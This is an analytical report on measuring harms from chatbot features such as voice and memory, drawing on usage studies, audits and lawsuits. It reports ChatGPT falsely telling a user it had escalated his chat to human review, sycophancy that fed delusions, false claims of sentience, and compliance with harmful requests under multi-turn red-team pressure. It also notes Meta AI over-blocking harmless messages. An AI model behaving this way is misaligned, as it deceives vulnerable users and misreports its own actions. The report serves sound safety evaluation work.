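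A company can test this without involving anyone in distress. Volunteers could act out a scripted call while cooking or using a driving simulator, then say what help the assistant offered and how they would get it. The company would compare their answers with those of volunteers looking at a phone.

### What a test should vary

A quiet room with one adult and a phone in hand is the easiest setting for a voice product. A test of hands-free use should include harder ones:

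| What to vary | Settings to include | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Room noise | Quiet, television, music from the device itself | False activations per hour, missed requests |
| Number of speakers | One person, several people talking over each other | Replies to speech meant for someone else |
| Age of speakers | Adults only, adults with children | Missed requests, children whom the system treats as adults |
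| Screen | In view, out of view, none | Users who understood the support on offer |

The speech samples should also include a range of accents and languages. Dubois and colleagues found that Spanish dialogue and unclear speech set off many false activations, so people who speak another language at home may experience more of them. Recordings of children need their parents' consent, and adults imitating children are a poor substitute for testing how well the system recognises real children.

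The screen has no obvious effect on activation, so the test can leave it out and cover 12 combinations of noise, number of speakers and age. At 60 hours each, the test would take 720 hours, or three days in ten rooms. Even a good device, with a true rate of 0.01 false activations per hour, would activate falsely at least once in 45 per cent of the 60-hour runs. The company should therefore report the count for each combination, with its margin of error, instead of failing the device after one false activation.

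## What usage data from deployed products shows

A company with a live product can study the conversations it already stores instead of simulating users. These conversations are private, and there are far too many for people to read, so companies use language models to label them.

### How companies label conversations automatically

A classifier of this kind is a language model that labels a conversation yes, no or unsure on one question, such as whether the assistant calls the user by a pet name. The company keeps the label without the text of the conversation and counts the labels to estimate prevalence.

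*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 classifiers for emotional content. Five broad classifiers cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If one of them flags a conversation, the system runs related, narrower classifiers for signs such as affectionate language. This saves a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion.

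If one flagged message is enough to flag a whole conversation, longer conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of messages would flag about 5 per cent of five-message conversations and 40 per cent of fifty-message ones. A feature that only made conversations longer would seem to make them more emotional. For their main analysis of ChatGPT, Phang and colleagues had the classifiers judge each conversation as a whole.

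Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analyses conversations in stages. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. Software then grouped similar cases, and a model summarised each group so that the researchers could see patterns without reading the conversations.

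The screening step kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations, and over 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every moderate case as severe would pass while badly overstating the number of severe cases.

People still read some messages, in addition to automated review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reads disturbing ChatGPT messages and can't keep up.

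### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Published descriptions of OpenAI's affective-use study give different figures for its size. OpenAI's public summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". The paper by Phang and colleagues reports over 3 million conversations and roughly 36 million classifications, about twelve per conversation. The summary's figure probably refers to classifications, so 3 million is the better figure for the number of conversations.

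The study compared heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of its other users. Anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any day joined the heavy group permanently. Because both groups used voice, the comparison can't show how voice differs from text.

In November 2024, 4,076 people, including 1,743 heavy users, answered a short survey about ChatGPT. Heavy users and the other respondents gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey appeared on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so it did not reach people who talked to ChatGPT on a phone and never opened the site.

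The difference was larger in the classifier results. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often, and some, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues looked closely at about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English. Most of them rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. An average over all users would hide the top tenth, for whom the classifiers fired regularly, and in a few cases in more than half of a person's conversations.

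Around 400 people had both survey answers and enough English conversations to compare. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real.

Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users for up to three months. Emotional use stayed level or fell for most of them, but rose for a minority. Some decline was likely regardless of the product's effect, because people entered the group on a day when their use was unusually heavy. The researchers couldn't tell whether the increases came from the model or from events in people's lives.

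### Why voice users and text users aren't comparable

In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most of the classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. This difference does not by itself show that voice makes people emotional.

But when researchers assigned voice or text at random in the 28-day trial, they found no clear sign that voice led to more emotional conversations. ChatGPT's replies contained more emotional cues in the text group. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The trial doesn't rule out some effect of voice, because the researchers set many of the topics and gave the voices special personalities, but the three- to tenfold gap in the usage data is poor evidence for one.

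Self-selection can produce a large gap in loneliness between voice and text users even if voice has no effect on loneliness. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are lonely. Half of the lonely users choose voice, and so do a tenth of the other 900. Voice then has 140 users, of whom 50, or 36 per cent, are lonely. Of the 860 who stay with text, 50, or 6 per cent, are lonely. Voice users are therefore about six times as likely to be lonely.

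Adjusting for age or past use helps only if the company has recorded what leads people to use a feature. Few companies know, for example, which users were lonely before they signed up.

A staggered launch offers a way round this when a company hasn't randomised access. The company compares the change among everyone in the first place to get the feature with the change among everyone in a place still waiting for it:

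effect of the launch = change where the feature launched − change where it had not yet launched

Suppose a company launches voice in Canada in March and in Australia in June. Between February and May, the share of weekly users showing emotional reliance rises from 0.15 to 0.19 per cent in Canada and from 0.16 to 0.18 per cent in Australia. The estimated effect of the launch is Canada's rise minus Australia's, or 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02 percentage points. It doesn't matter which Canadians chose voice, because the Canadian figure covers all weekly users there.

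The method assumes that the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the launch. The company can check whether they changed by similar amounts in the months before it. Canada and Australia would be a bad pair if loneliness follows the seasons, because their seasons are opposite. OpenAI's launches often start with paying subscribers in the United States, and comparing them with free users elsewhere would require the same check.

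A change of default can also help estimate a feature's effect, because it reaches people who didn't seek the feature out. If opening the app in voice mode raised the share of people using voice from 10 to 30 per cent, and the rate of emotional reliance rose by 0.01 percentage points across all users, the average effect on those who switched would be 0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05 percentage points. This calculation is valid only if nothing else changed and the new default affects reliance only through voice. The result applies to people who start using voice because of the default, who may be less at risk than people who seek it out.

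OpenAI made a change of this kind in August 2026, when it began automatically placing users it believes to be under 18 in ChatGPT for Teens. It could compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, who should otherwise be similar. The teen version differs in several ways, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of those differences.

### How many users show signs of crisis

The best-known prevalence figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

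| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, the first row corresponded to roughly 560,000 people and each of the other rows to 1.2 million. At today's 1.2 billion users, the same rates would give 840,000 and 1.8 million. Some people are counted in more than one row, and OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

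The two columns don't always count the same thing. For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly figure is still 0.15 per cent of regular users if the same people show signs every week, but 7.8 per cent if different people do each week.

OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies in live traffic by 65 per cent for mental health and for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80 per cent for emotional reliance. It didn't publish the rates before and after the update. An 80 per cent cut could be a fall from 10 to 2 per cent, or from 1 to 0.2 per cent, which would leave a tenth as many bad replies. OpenAI also didn't break the figures down by feature, so readers can't tell from them whether the problems are more common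 with voice or memory.

### When most alarms are false

When something is rare, most of the cases that even a good classifier flags are false positives. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and specificity is the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone. Take a true prevalence of 0.15 per cent, a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent, and apply the classifier to a million users:

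| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Really show the problem | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Don't show it | 998,500 | 9,985 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,335 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or 12 per cent, have the problem. The raw flagged rate is 1.13 per cent, more than seven times the true rate. If a company sent a crisis message to everyone flagged, nearly nine in ten recipients would not have the problem.

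If the company knows the two accuracy figures, it can correct the rate with what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true prevalence = (raw rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001335 ÷ 0.89 = 0.0015, or 0.15 per cent.

The correction is very sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the company assumed a specificity of 99 per cent, it would estimate a prevalence of 0.26 per cent if the true figure was 98.9, and 0.04 per cent if it was 99.1. The company would need to check about 38,000 ordinary users by hand to measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point.

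Checking a sample of the flagged cases is cheaper:

true prevalence = raw rate × share of flags that are real ÷ sensitivity

If reviewers looked at 1,000 flagged users and confirmed 119, the estimate would again be about 0.15 per cent, with a range of roughly 0.12 to 0.18. That range assumes the sensitivity is known, but sensitivity is hard to measure because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain only one or two missed cases. The company also needs people to read private conversations, ideally with the users' consent.

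OpenAI doesn't say whether its 0.15 per cent figure is a raw or a corrected rate. It can't be the raw output of a classifier with 99 per cent specificity, because false alarms alone would produce a rate of about 1 per cent.

False alarms also make differences between features look smaller. If voice doubled the true prevalence from 0.15 to 0.30 per cent, the raw rate would rise only from 1.13 to 1.27 per cent, an increase of 12 per cent. The company can recover the true difference by dividing the gap between the raw rates by 0.89, provided the classifier is equally accurate for both groups.

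The classifier may be less accurate on voice transcripts, which contain recognition errors and other people's remarks. If these lowered its specificity to 98.8 per cent, the raw rate for voice would reach 1.33 per cent even if the real problem had not changed. That would look worse than the true doubling. A company should therefore measure a classifier's accuracy separately for each feature it compares.

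### Where live measurements and offline tests differ

Companies also use live traffic to measure how often a model responds badly, and the results don't always match offline tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports both live and offline results for two models and their predecessors. In the table, the offline score is the share of acceptable responses to difficult examples.

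| Model and subject | Offline score, old to new | Live A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | 0.944 to 0.883 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | 0.986 to 0.945 | Worse, low confidence |
| Thinking, mental health | 0.466 to 0.684 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | 0.812 to 0.785 | Better, high confidence |

The two methods agree in two rows and disagree in the other two. The only live result in which OpenAI had high confidence contradicts the offline test.

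Both could be right, because the offline conversations are close to a worst case and most live ones are presumably milder. A new model might handle common cases better and extreme ones worse, which would improve the live average even though the people in the most danger got worse replies.

Live measurements can also capture changes in user behavior. But OpenAI says the error bars are wide because bad replies on these subjects are very rare and A/B tests are small. It continues measuring after launch to narrow the error bars.

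### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for a different kind of harm, disempowerment, in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. By their definition, an interaction disempowers people if it leads them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

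About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Typically the model confirmed what the user already believed, for example that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

The researchers also looked for evidence that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They regard these figures as probable lower bounds, since someone who regrets taking advice may never return to say so. The published margins are narrow (0.045 to 0.052 per cent for beliefs), but they account only for sampling error, not for the classifier's mistakes.

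The rates by topic matter most for testing features. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on health, and under 1 per cent of those on software. Software made up some 40 per cent of use. If a feature moved 10 per cent of all conversations from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points, even if Claude answered every question as before.

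The team also examined conversations that users had rated, from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed, and the researchers don't attribute the rise to any model. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which is another reason not to treat ratings as a safety measure.

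Because of privacy limits, Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately. This method suits a product without memory better than one with memory, where a user may continue discussing the same worry across fifty chats. OpenAI has acknowledged in its own safety work that signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". A company testing memory would need to link a user's conversations, which reveals more about that person than any single conversation does.

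### Surveys of young people who use AI as a companion

Usage data covers one company's product and contains little information about the rest of a person's life. Researchers can use surveys to ask about every product someone uses, and about their friends, family and money.

The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82 per cent had used AI to look things up, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion must have had one. Young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI this way.

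A separate survey in 11 countries by the Christian youth organisation Young Life produced a similar figure. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that more than a third of respondents said they had an AI companion, and that most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

Gallup's figure of a third of young people is more than 200 times OpenAI's 0.15 per cent, but the two measure different things. Gallup asked whether people had used any AI for company. OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users of all ages who showed signs of unusually strong attachment in a given week. Someone can use AI for company without depending on it.

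Survey answers also depend on who is asked and how. Gallup found that 20 per cent of young people in the United States, Britain and Canada used AI at least once a day. A year earlier, nearly a third of the 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 polled by the Pew Research Center said they used chatbots daily, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Differences in age, country and wording could explain the gap, so these figures don't show that use has fallen.

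In a Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't determine from the findings whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. The survey was cross-sectional, meaning it questioned each person once, so it doesn't show whether people were lonely before they started using AI as a friend.

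*New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), which appears to cover the same study, reports that young people's wellbeing was more strongly linked to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. Any of these could plausibly be the underlying cause. For example, feeling unsafe at home may lead a teenager both to feel lonely and to talk to a chatbot at night, and taking away the chatbot would not make the home safer.

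Surveys like these are still useful for planning. Based on the results, many of the young people who get a new voice feature will probably try it for companionship, so tests before launch should include that use. But companies can't predict from these surveys whether the feature will make those people lonelier.

### What a company should publish for each feature

OpenAI already releases some usage data. Its *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers use by age, country and gender inferred from names, and *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers how people's use grows over time. According to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), the company released its first report on teenagers' use in October.

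Broad categories of use can leave out the use that matters most. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week, but the same teenagers could also be using it for company every night, which this figure would not show.

To judge a feature such as voice, outsiders would need five kinds of figure, published before and after launch:

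| Figure | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Users | People who used the feature that week, and people who had access to it |
| Minutes | Total minutes and the median per user, leaving out accidental activations |
| Heavy use | Share of users above a fixed limit, such as an hour a day, and their share of all minutes |
| Age group | All the other figures for under-18s and for adults, with the error rate of any age estimates |
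| Problem rate | Share of users and of conversations with each problem, and how often the system responded badly |

Heavy use should be defined by a set number of minutes. OpenAI's 2025 definition, the top 1,000 users on any day, always includes 1,000 people, so it can't show whether heavy use is becoming more common. The group it selects also becomes more extreme as the product grows.

Companies should report the classifier's sensitivity and specificity alongside the problem rate. Otherwise, a company that improved its classifier from catching 45 per cent of cases to catching 90 per cent could appear to have twice as many users in crisis, while a competitor that made little effort to detect cases would seem to have the safer product.

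## Outside audits, case reports and lawsuits

People outside an AI company can gather evidence beyond the figures it publishes. Researchers can open accounts and test the finished product, and users who believe it harmed them can publish their conversations or sue. Audits produce numbers based on conversations that the auditors design. Case reports can cover weeks of real use, but usually by only one person.

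### The Canadian audit of four chatbots

In May and June 2026, *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI for six kinds of harmful content listed in Canada's proposed Bill C-34, such as material that encourages children to harm themselves.

The audit divides safety into three layers. The innermost is the model, including any refusals it learned in training. The company builds two systems around the model. Other firms' software uses the developer system through an application programming interface (API), often with few added filters. The public uses the consumer system, an app or website to which the company can add more filters, hidden instructions and age checks. Outsiders can't access the model directly, so Steel and colleagues compared the developer and consumer systems.

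In each test, a language model played a determined user who began with a harmless subject and worked towards a harmful request over up to 20 messages. Another model judged whether the chatbot had fully complied. Each system faced 60 conversations, with three attempts at each of ten harmful goals in each of two languages. The table shows the share of conversations in which the chatbot fully complied.

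| Chatbot | Developer system | Consumer system |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

The overall figure was 145 of 420 conversations (35 per cent). It measures resistance to deliberate pressure, not how often ordinary users receive harmful content.

ChatGPT complied much less often in the app than through the API. In the app, OpenAI gave the researchers' free account GPT-5.3-mini 93 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 the rest, while the API test used GPT-5.3-chat. The different models, the app's safeguards or both could explain the gap. OpenAI could settle the question by running both tests on the same model.

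Meta AI got its low score partly because its filter blocked 87 per cent of conversations, mostly at the harmless opening message. It also often locked the account for 24 hours. The self-harm tests opened with subjects such as coping with pressure at school, and Meta AI blocked 10 of those 12 conversations. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't score chatbots on wrongly blocking harmless requests, so a chatbot that blocked too much to be useful could have ranked first.

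For 27 per cent of the combinations of system, language and goal, the chatbot fully complied in one attempt but not in another. Some of this variation arose because the attacking model worded its messages differently each time, but a single passed test is still weak evidence of safety.

Google released a new version of Gemini during the audit, so the researchers repeated the developer tests. The overall compliance rate rose only slightly, from 58 to 62 per cent. But compliance on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 conversations to 4, while compliance on bullying children rose from 1 of 6 to all 6. A company that adds a feature and checks only the overall rate could miss changes like these.

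The audit can't show how persistent memory affects these results. All four apps have it, and the researchers couldn't always turn it off or open a new account for every conversation. They found no reply that referred to an earlier chat, but memory could influence a reply without appearing in it. The audit cost about $42 in API fees, plus staff time and the team's own computing, so a company could easily afford to repeat it with memory on and off, as the memory benchmarks do.

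### Testing the API in place of the app

Most researchers test models through an API because it is easier to automate. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) measured what API testing misses by putting 401 multiple-choice questions on social bias and safety to the ChatGPT website and to the API version of the same model, GPT-5.3 Instant. They asked each question in both places, three times with web search on and three times with it off, for a total of 4,812 responses.

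| Share of answers correct | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| Bias, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| Safety, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| Safety, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

These results show that the measured effect of a deployment feature such as web search can depend on where it is tested. On the safety questions, turning search on lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points through the API but by only 1.5 in the app. A company that tested search only through the API would have estimated a drop about five times as large as the one in the app.

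Some of the difference between app and API answers is ordinary variation between attempts, which Encarnación and colleagues measured by comparing pairs of answers. On safety questions without search, two API answers disagreed 4.3 per cent of the time, two app answers 8.2 per cent, and one answer from each 10.3 per cent. With search on, the app and the API also relied on largely different evidence, with only 4 per cent of the web pages they cited appearing in both.

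The paper's claim about refusals is weaker because it rests on only six refusals, all to questions about bias. It argues that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by asking again, and most of the six did disappear on another attempt.

The differences can be much larger in long personal conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play someone drawn to conspiracy theories, grand discoveries or other delusions. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT and graded the replies over 20 turns. The team ran 14 such conversations with each of GPT-4o and GPT-5, in both the app and the API.

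GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other bad behaviour, weighted by strength, through the API as in the ChatGPT app. It also suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 did somewhat worse in the app than through the API, but the gap was smaller. Tests through the API would therefore have overstated how much GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4o for people using ChatGPT.

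The API results weren't stable either. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good on these prompts. In October, under the same model name, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar factor. The two human graders agreed only moderately on individual behaviours, but their disagreement can't explain a reversal this large. The reversal also appears when a single automated grader scores both sets of responses.

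Neither study used memory, because Encarnación and colleagues stayed logged out and Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, 2025), 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini asked the chatbots set questions from their own accounts. The chatbots' answers differed meaningfully from those the same models gave without a user's account. This method includes the memories and settings people really have, but it can't separate their effects.

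### Open questions about ChatGPT for Teens

When OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for under-18s in August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, reviewed the announcement in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. Torney and Radesky, who wrote the review, support a separate experience for minors but hadn't yet been able to try this one. After OpenAI added parental controls in 2025, their organisation had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall and an "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support.

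ChatGPT's style settings may conflict with OpenAI's rules for the model. Teenagers can choose a friendly style and make ChatGPT warmer and more enthusiastic, but the rules say the model shouldn't encourage emotional dependence, use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. A model could follow every rule and still sound so affectionate that a teenager becomes attached to it.

OpenAI could test part of this by running the same simulated conversations at the lowest and highest warmth settings and checking whether the replies break the rules more often at the highest setting. Finding out how real teenagers respond would take a randomised trial, with consent from the teenagers and their parents.

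Torney and Radesky also ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, how quickly alerts reach parents, and how often the system fails to send them. Steel and colleagues found that none of the four companies they audited verified age at sign-up or published error rates for its age estimates. Alerts also don't help families that haven't linked their accounts, and Torney and Radesky warn that most families don't benefit from parental controls because people don't understand or adopt them.

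### Three hundred hours with ChatGPT

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living outside Toronto, came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. He reached this belief during 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT over 21 days, according to a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. That is an average of more than 14 hours a day. Brooks had no history of mental illness.

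Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT encouraged his grandiose beliefs and led him to think that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the conversation. ProPakistani's *300 Hours with ChatGPT Drove a Man to Delusion and Paranoia* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had escalated the chat to OpenAI for human review. Adler said even he briefly believed it.

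Brooks began to doubt the discovery when nobody he contacted about it replied. He then took ChatGPT's claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually answered that they weren't possible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it responded that none of the discovery was real. In an account carried by radio station WAER (2026), he described shame and suicidal thoughts afterwards, and said he was in therapy.

Gemini may have answered differently because it was the safer model or because it didn't have the three weeks of history that Brooks had with ChatGPT. ChatGPT might have given him the same answer as Gemini in a new chat with memory off. A company can test for the effect of history by taking a claim that a user and its chatbot have built up over hundreds of messages and asking the same model about it in a chat with no history.

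*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) begins the story on 6 May, about a week after OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering update to GPT-4o. If the delusion started then, the withdrawn version didn't cause it. OpenAI had restored an earlier version, which Sam Altman had reportedly also found too sycophantic.

Brooks sued OpenAI on 6 November 2025, alleging negligence, defective design, failure to warn users and unfair business practices. OpenAI told the press that he had been using an earlier version of ChatGPT. That doesn't explain how OpenAI's tests missed the problem, though it may be a good reason to expect newer versions to do better.

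### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August. According to an encyclopedia article on *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from telling them how he felt.

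The suit claims wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines also allege that OpenAI blocks users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

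OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 court filing, it said the full chat history showed ChatGPT directing Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it.

Even if the count of 100 is right, it doesn't show whether the safeguards worked, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and give dangerous help in the next. In the Canadian audit, 49 of the self-harm conversations included a crisis resource, but in three of those the chatbot still fully complied with the harmful request. A test that counts only referrals would score all 49 as successes. The Raines' allegations and OpenAI's figure could both be accurate, and the dispute over what caused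 the death would remain.

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raine and Brooks suits with ten others in one proceeding so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order does not decide whether any of the allegations is true.

Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs, including Brooks but not the Raines, had asked for the cases to be joined. They wrote that their suits and the Raines' all concern GPT-4o and blame the same features for psychological dependence:

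- persistent memory that collected intimate details
- a humanlike manner that conveyed empathy
- sycophancy that mirrored and affirmed users' emotions
- pressure to keep the conversation going
- availability at any hour, which could displace human relationships

By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number could reach 50 or more. The litigation could take years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The cases were still at an early stage a year after the Raines sued.

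Other suits are proceeding separately. Eight state attorneys general filed coordinated complaints against OpenAI on 14 October, many of which echo earlier claims against Meta over teenagers' use of social media (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### Safeguards in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post called *Helping people when they need it most*. In it, the company acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, because parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows.

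The claim that safeguards weaken during long conversations is stronger than the claim that long conversations contain more failures. Long conversations would contain more failures even if the failure rate per reply never changed. To find out whether safeguards weaken, a tester has to compare the failure rate at the tenth reply with the rate at the five-hundredth, using equally difficult messages.

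The audits offer some evidence from shorter conversations. Kirgis and colleagues found that, in the app, GPT-4o's suggestions to seek help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, even as the simulated user continued. GPT-5's suggestions became more frequent and peaked near the end. The decline in GPT-4o fits OpenAI's description, and GPT-5's results suggest that a company can correct it. But these conversations lasted only 20 turns, which is far shorter than a million words.

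Of the self-harm conversations in the Canadian audit that included a crisis resource, 86 per cent had one by the fourth turn. A chatbot that hadn't offered one by then rarely did later, even as the requests became more explicit. Some conversations ended early because the chatbot complied or blocked the user, which left fewer chances for a late referral.

Voice and memory make this problem more important, since voice may lengthen conversations and memory can carry a subject from one chat to the next. A new chat might restore the model's safeguards, or the stored notes might weaken them again. A company could test this by sending the same difficult message at the end of a long conversation, in a new chat with memory of that conversation, and in a new chat without memory, then comparing the replies.

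### Turning a case into a test

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. Brooks's transcript shows that ChatGPT could falsely claim to have reported a conversation to OpenAI's staff, so testers should check what an assistant says when a frightened user asks it to alert someone. They would need a system-level test, because whether the claim is true depends on what the product can do.

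Further cases make a pattern more credible. KION describes a man named James who built a computer system in his basement to house a chatbot he thought was conscious. He recognised his own experience when he read about Brooks.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers read samples of the 391,562 messages to develop categories, then used an automated grader to label the messages. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21 per cent the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. About one in three times that a user admitted to thinking about violence, the reply was encouraging.

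Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues say that safeguards may have weakened as conversations went on, or people may have kept talking because the chatbot seemed to love them.

The percentages describe people whom the researchers found through a support group, news coverage and appeals for volunteers, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion. The sample therefore can't show how common delusional spirals are, or whether chatbots flatter these users more than they flatter other people. A useful next study would compare these logs with those of people who used the same model for as many hours and came to no harm.

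Lawsuits don't show how common serious harm is either. Most people who are harmed never sue, so two dozen suits against a company with more than a billion users don't mean that serious harm is extremely rare. Some of the people who did sue may also fail to prove that ChatGPT was responsible. OpenAI's estimates from usage data are a better starting point for measuring prevalence, despite their weaknesses.

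Blaming one feature is harder still, because the plaintiffs used them all together. Suppose memory was on in all 12 of the cases the court first grouped. If 90 per cent of comparable users have it on, 12 people chosen at random would all have it on 28 per cent of the time, so its presence in every case would be little evidence that memory was to blame. A humanlike manner and constant availability are equally hard to blame on this basis, because practically every ChatGPT user gets both.

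With a user's consent, OpenAI could replay a harmful conversation. It could stop the transcript at selected points, generate the next reply with and without the stored memories, and have graders compare the two without knowing which was which. If the replies without memory challenged a delusion much more often, OpenAI would have good evidence that memory had made the answers worse. It still wouldn't know whether the user would have talked for fewer hours without memory.

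## Turning the evidence into a launch decision

Lawsuits and donated transcripts can show that a feature is capable of hurting someone, but they only become available after the company has launched it. The evidence a company gathers before launch depends largely on what its own rules and the law require it to review.

### What triggers a review now

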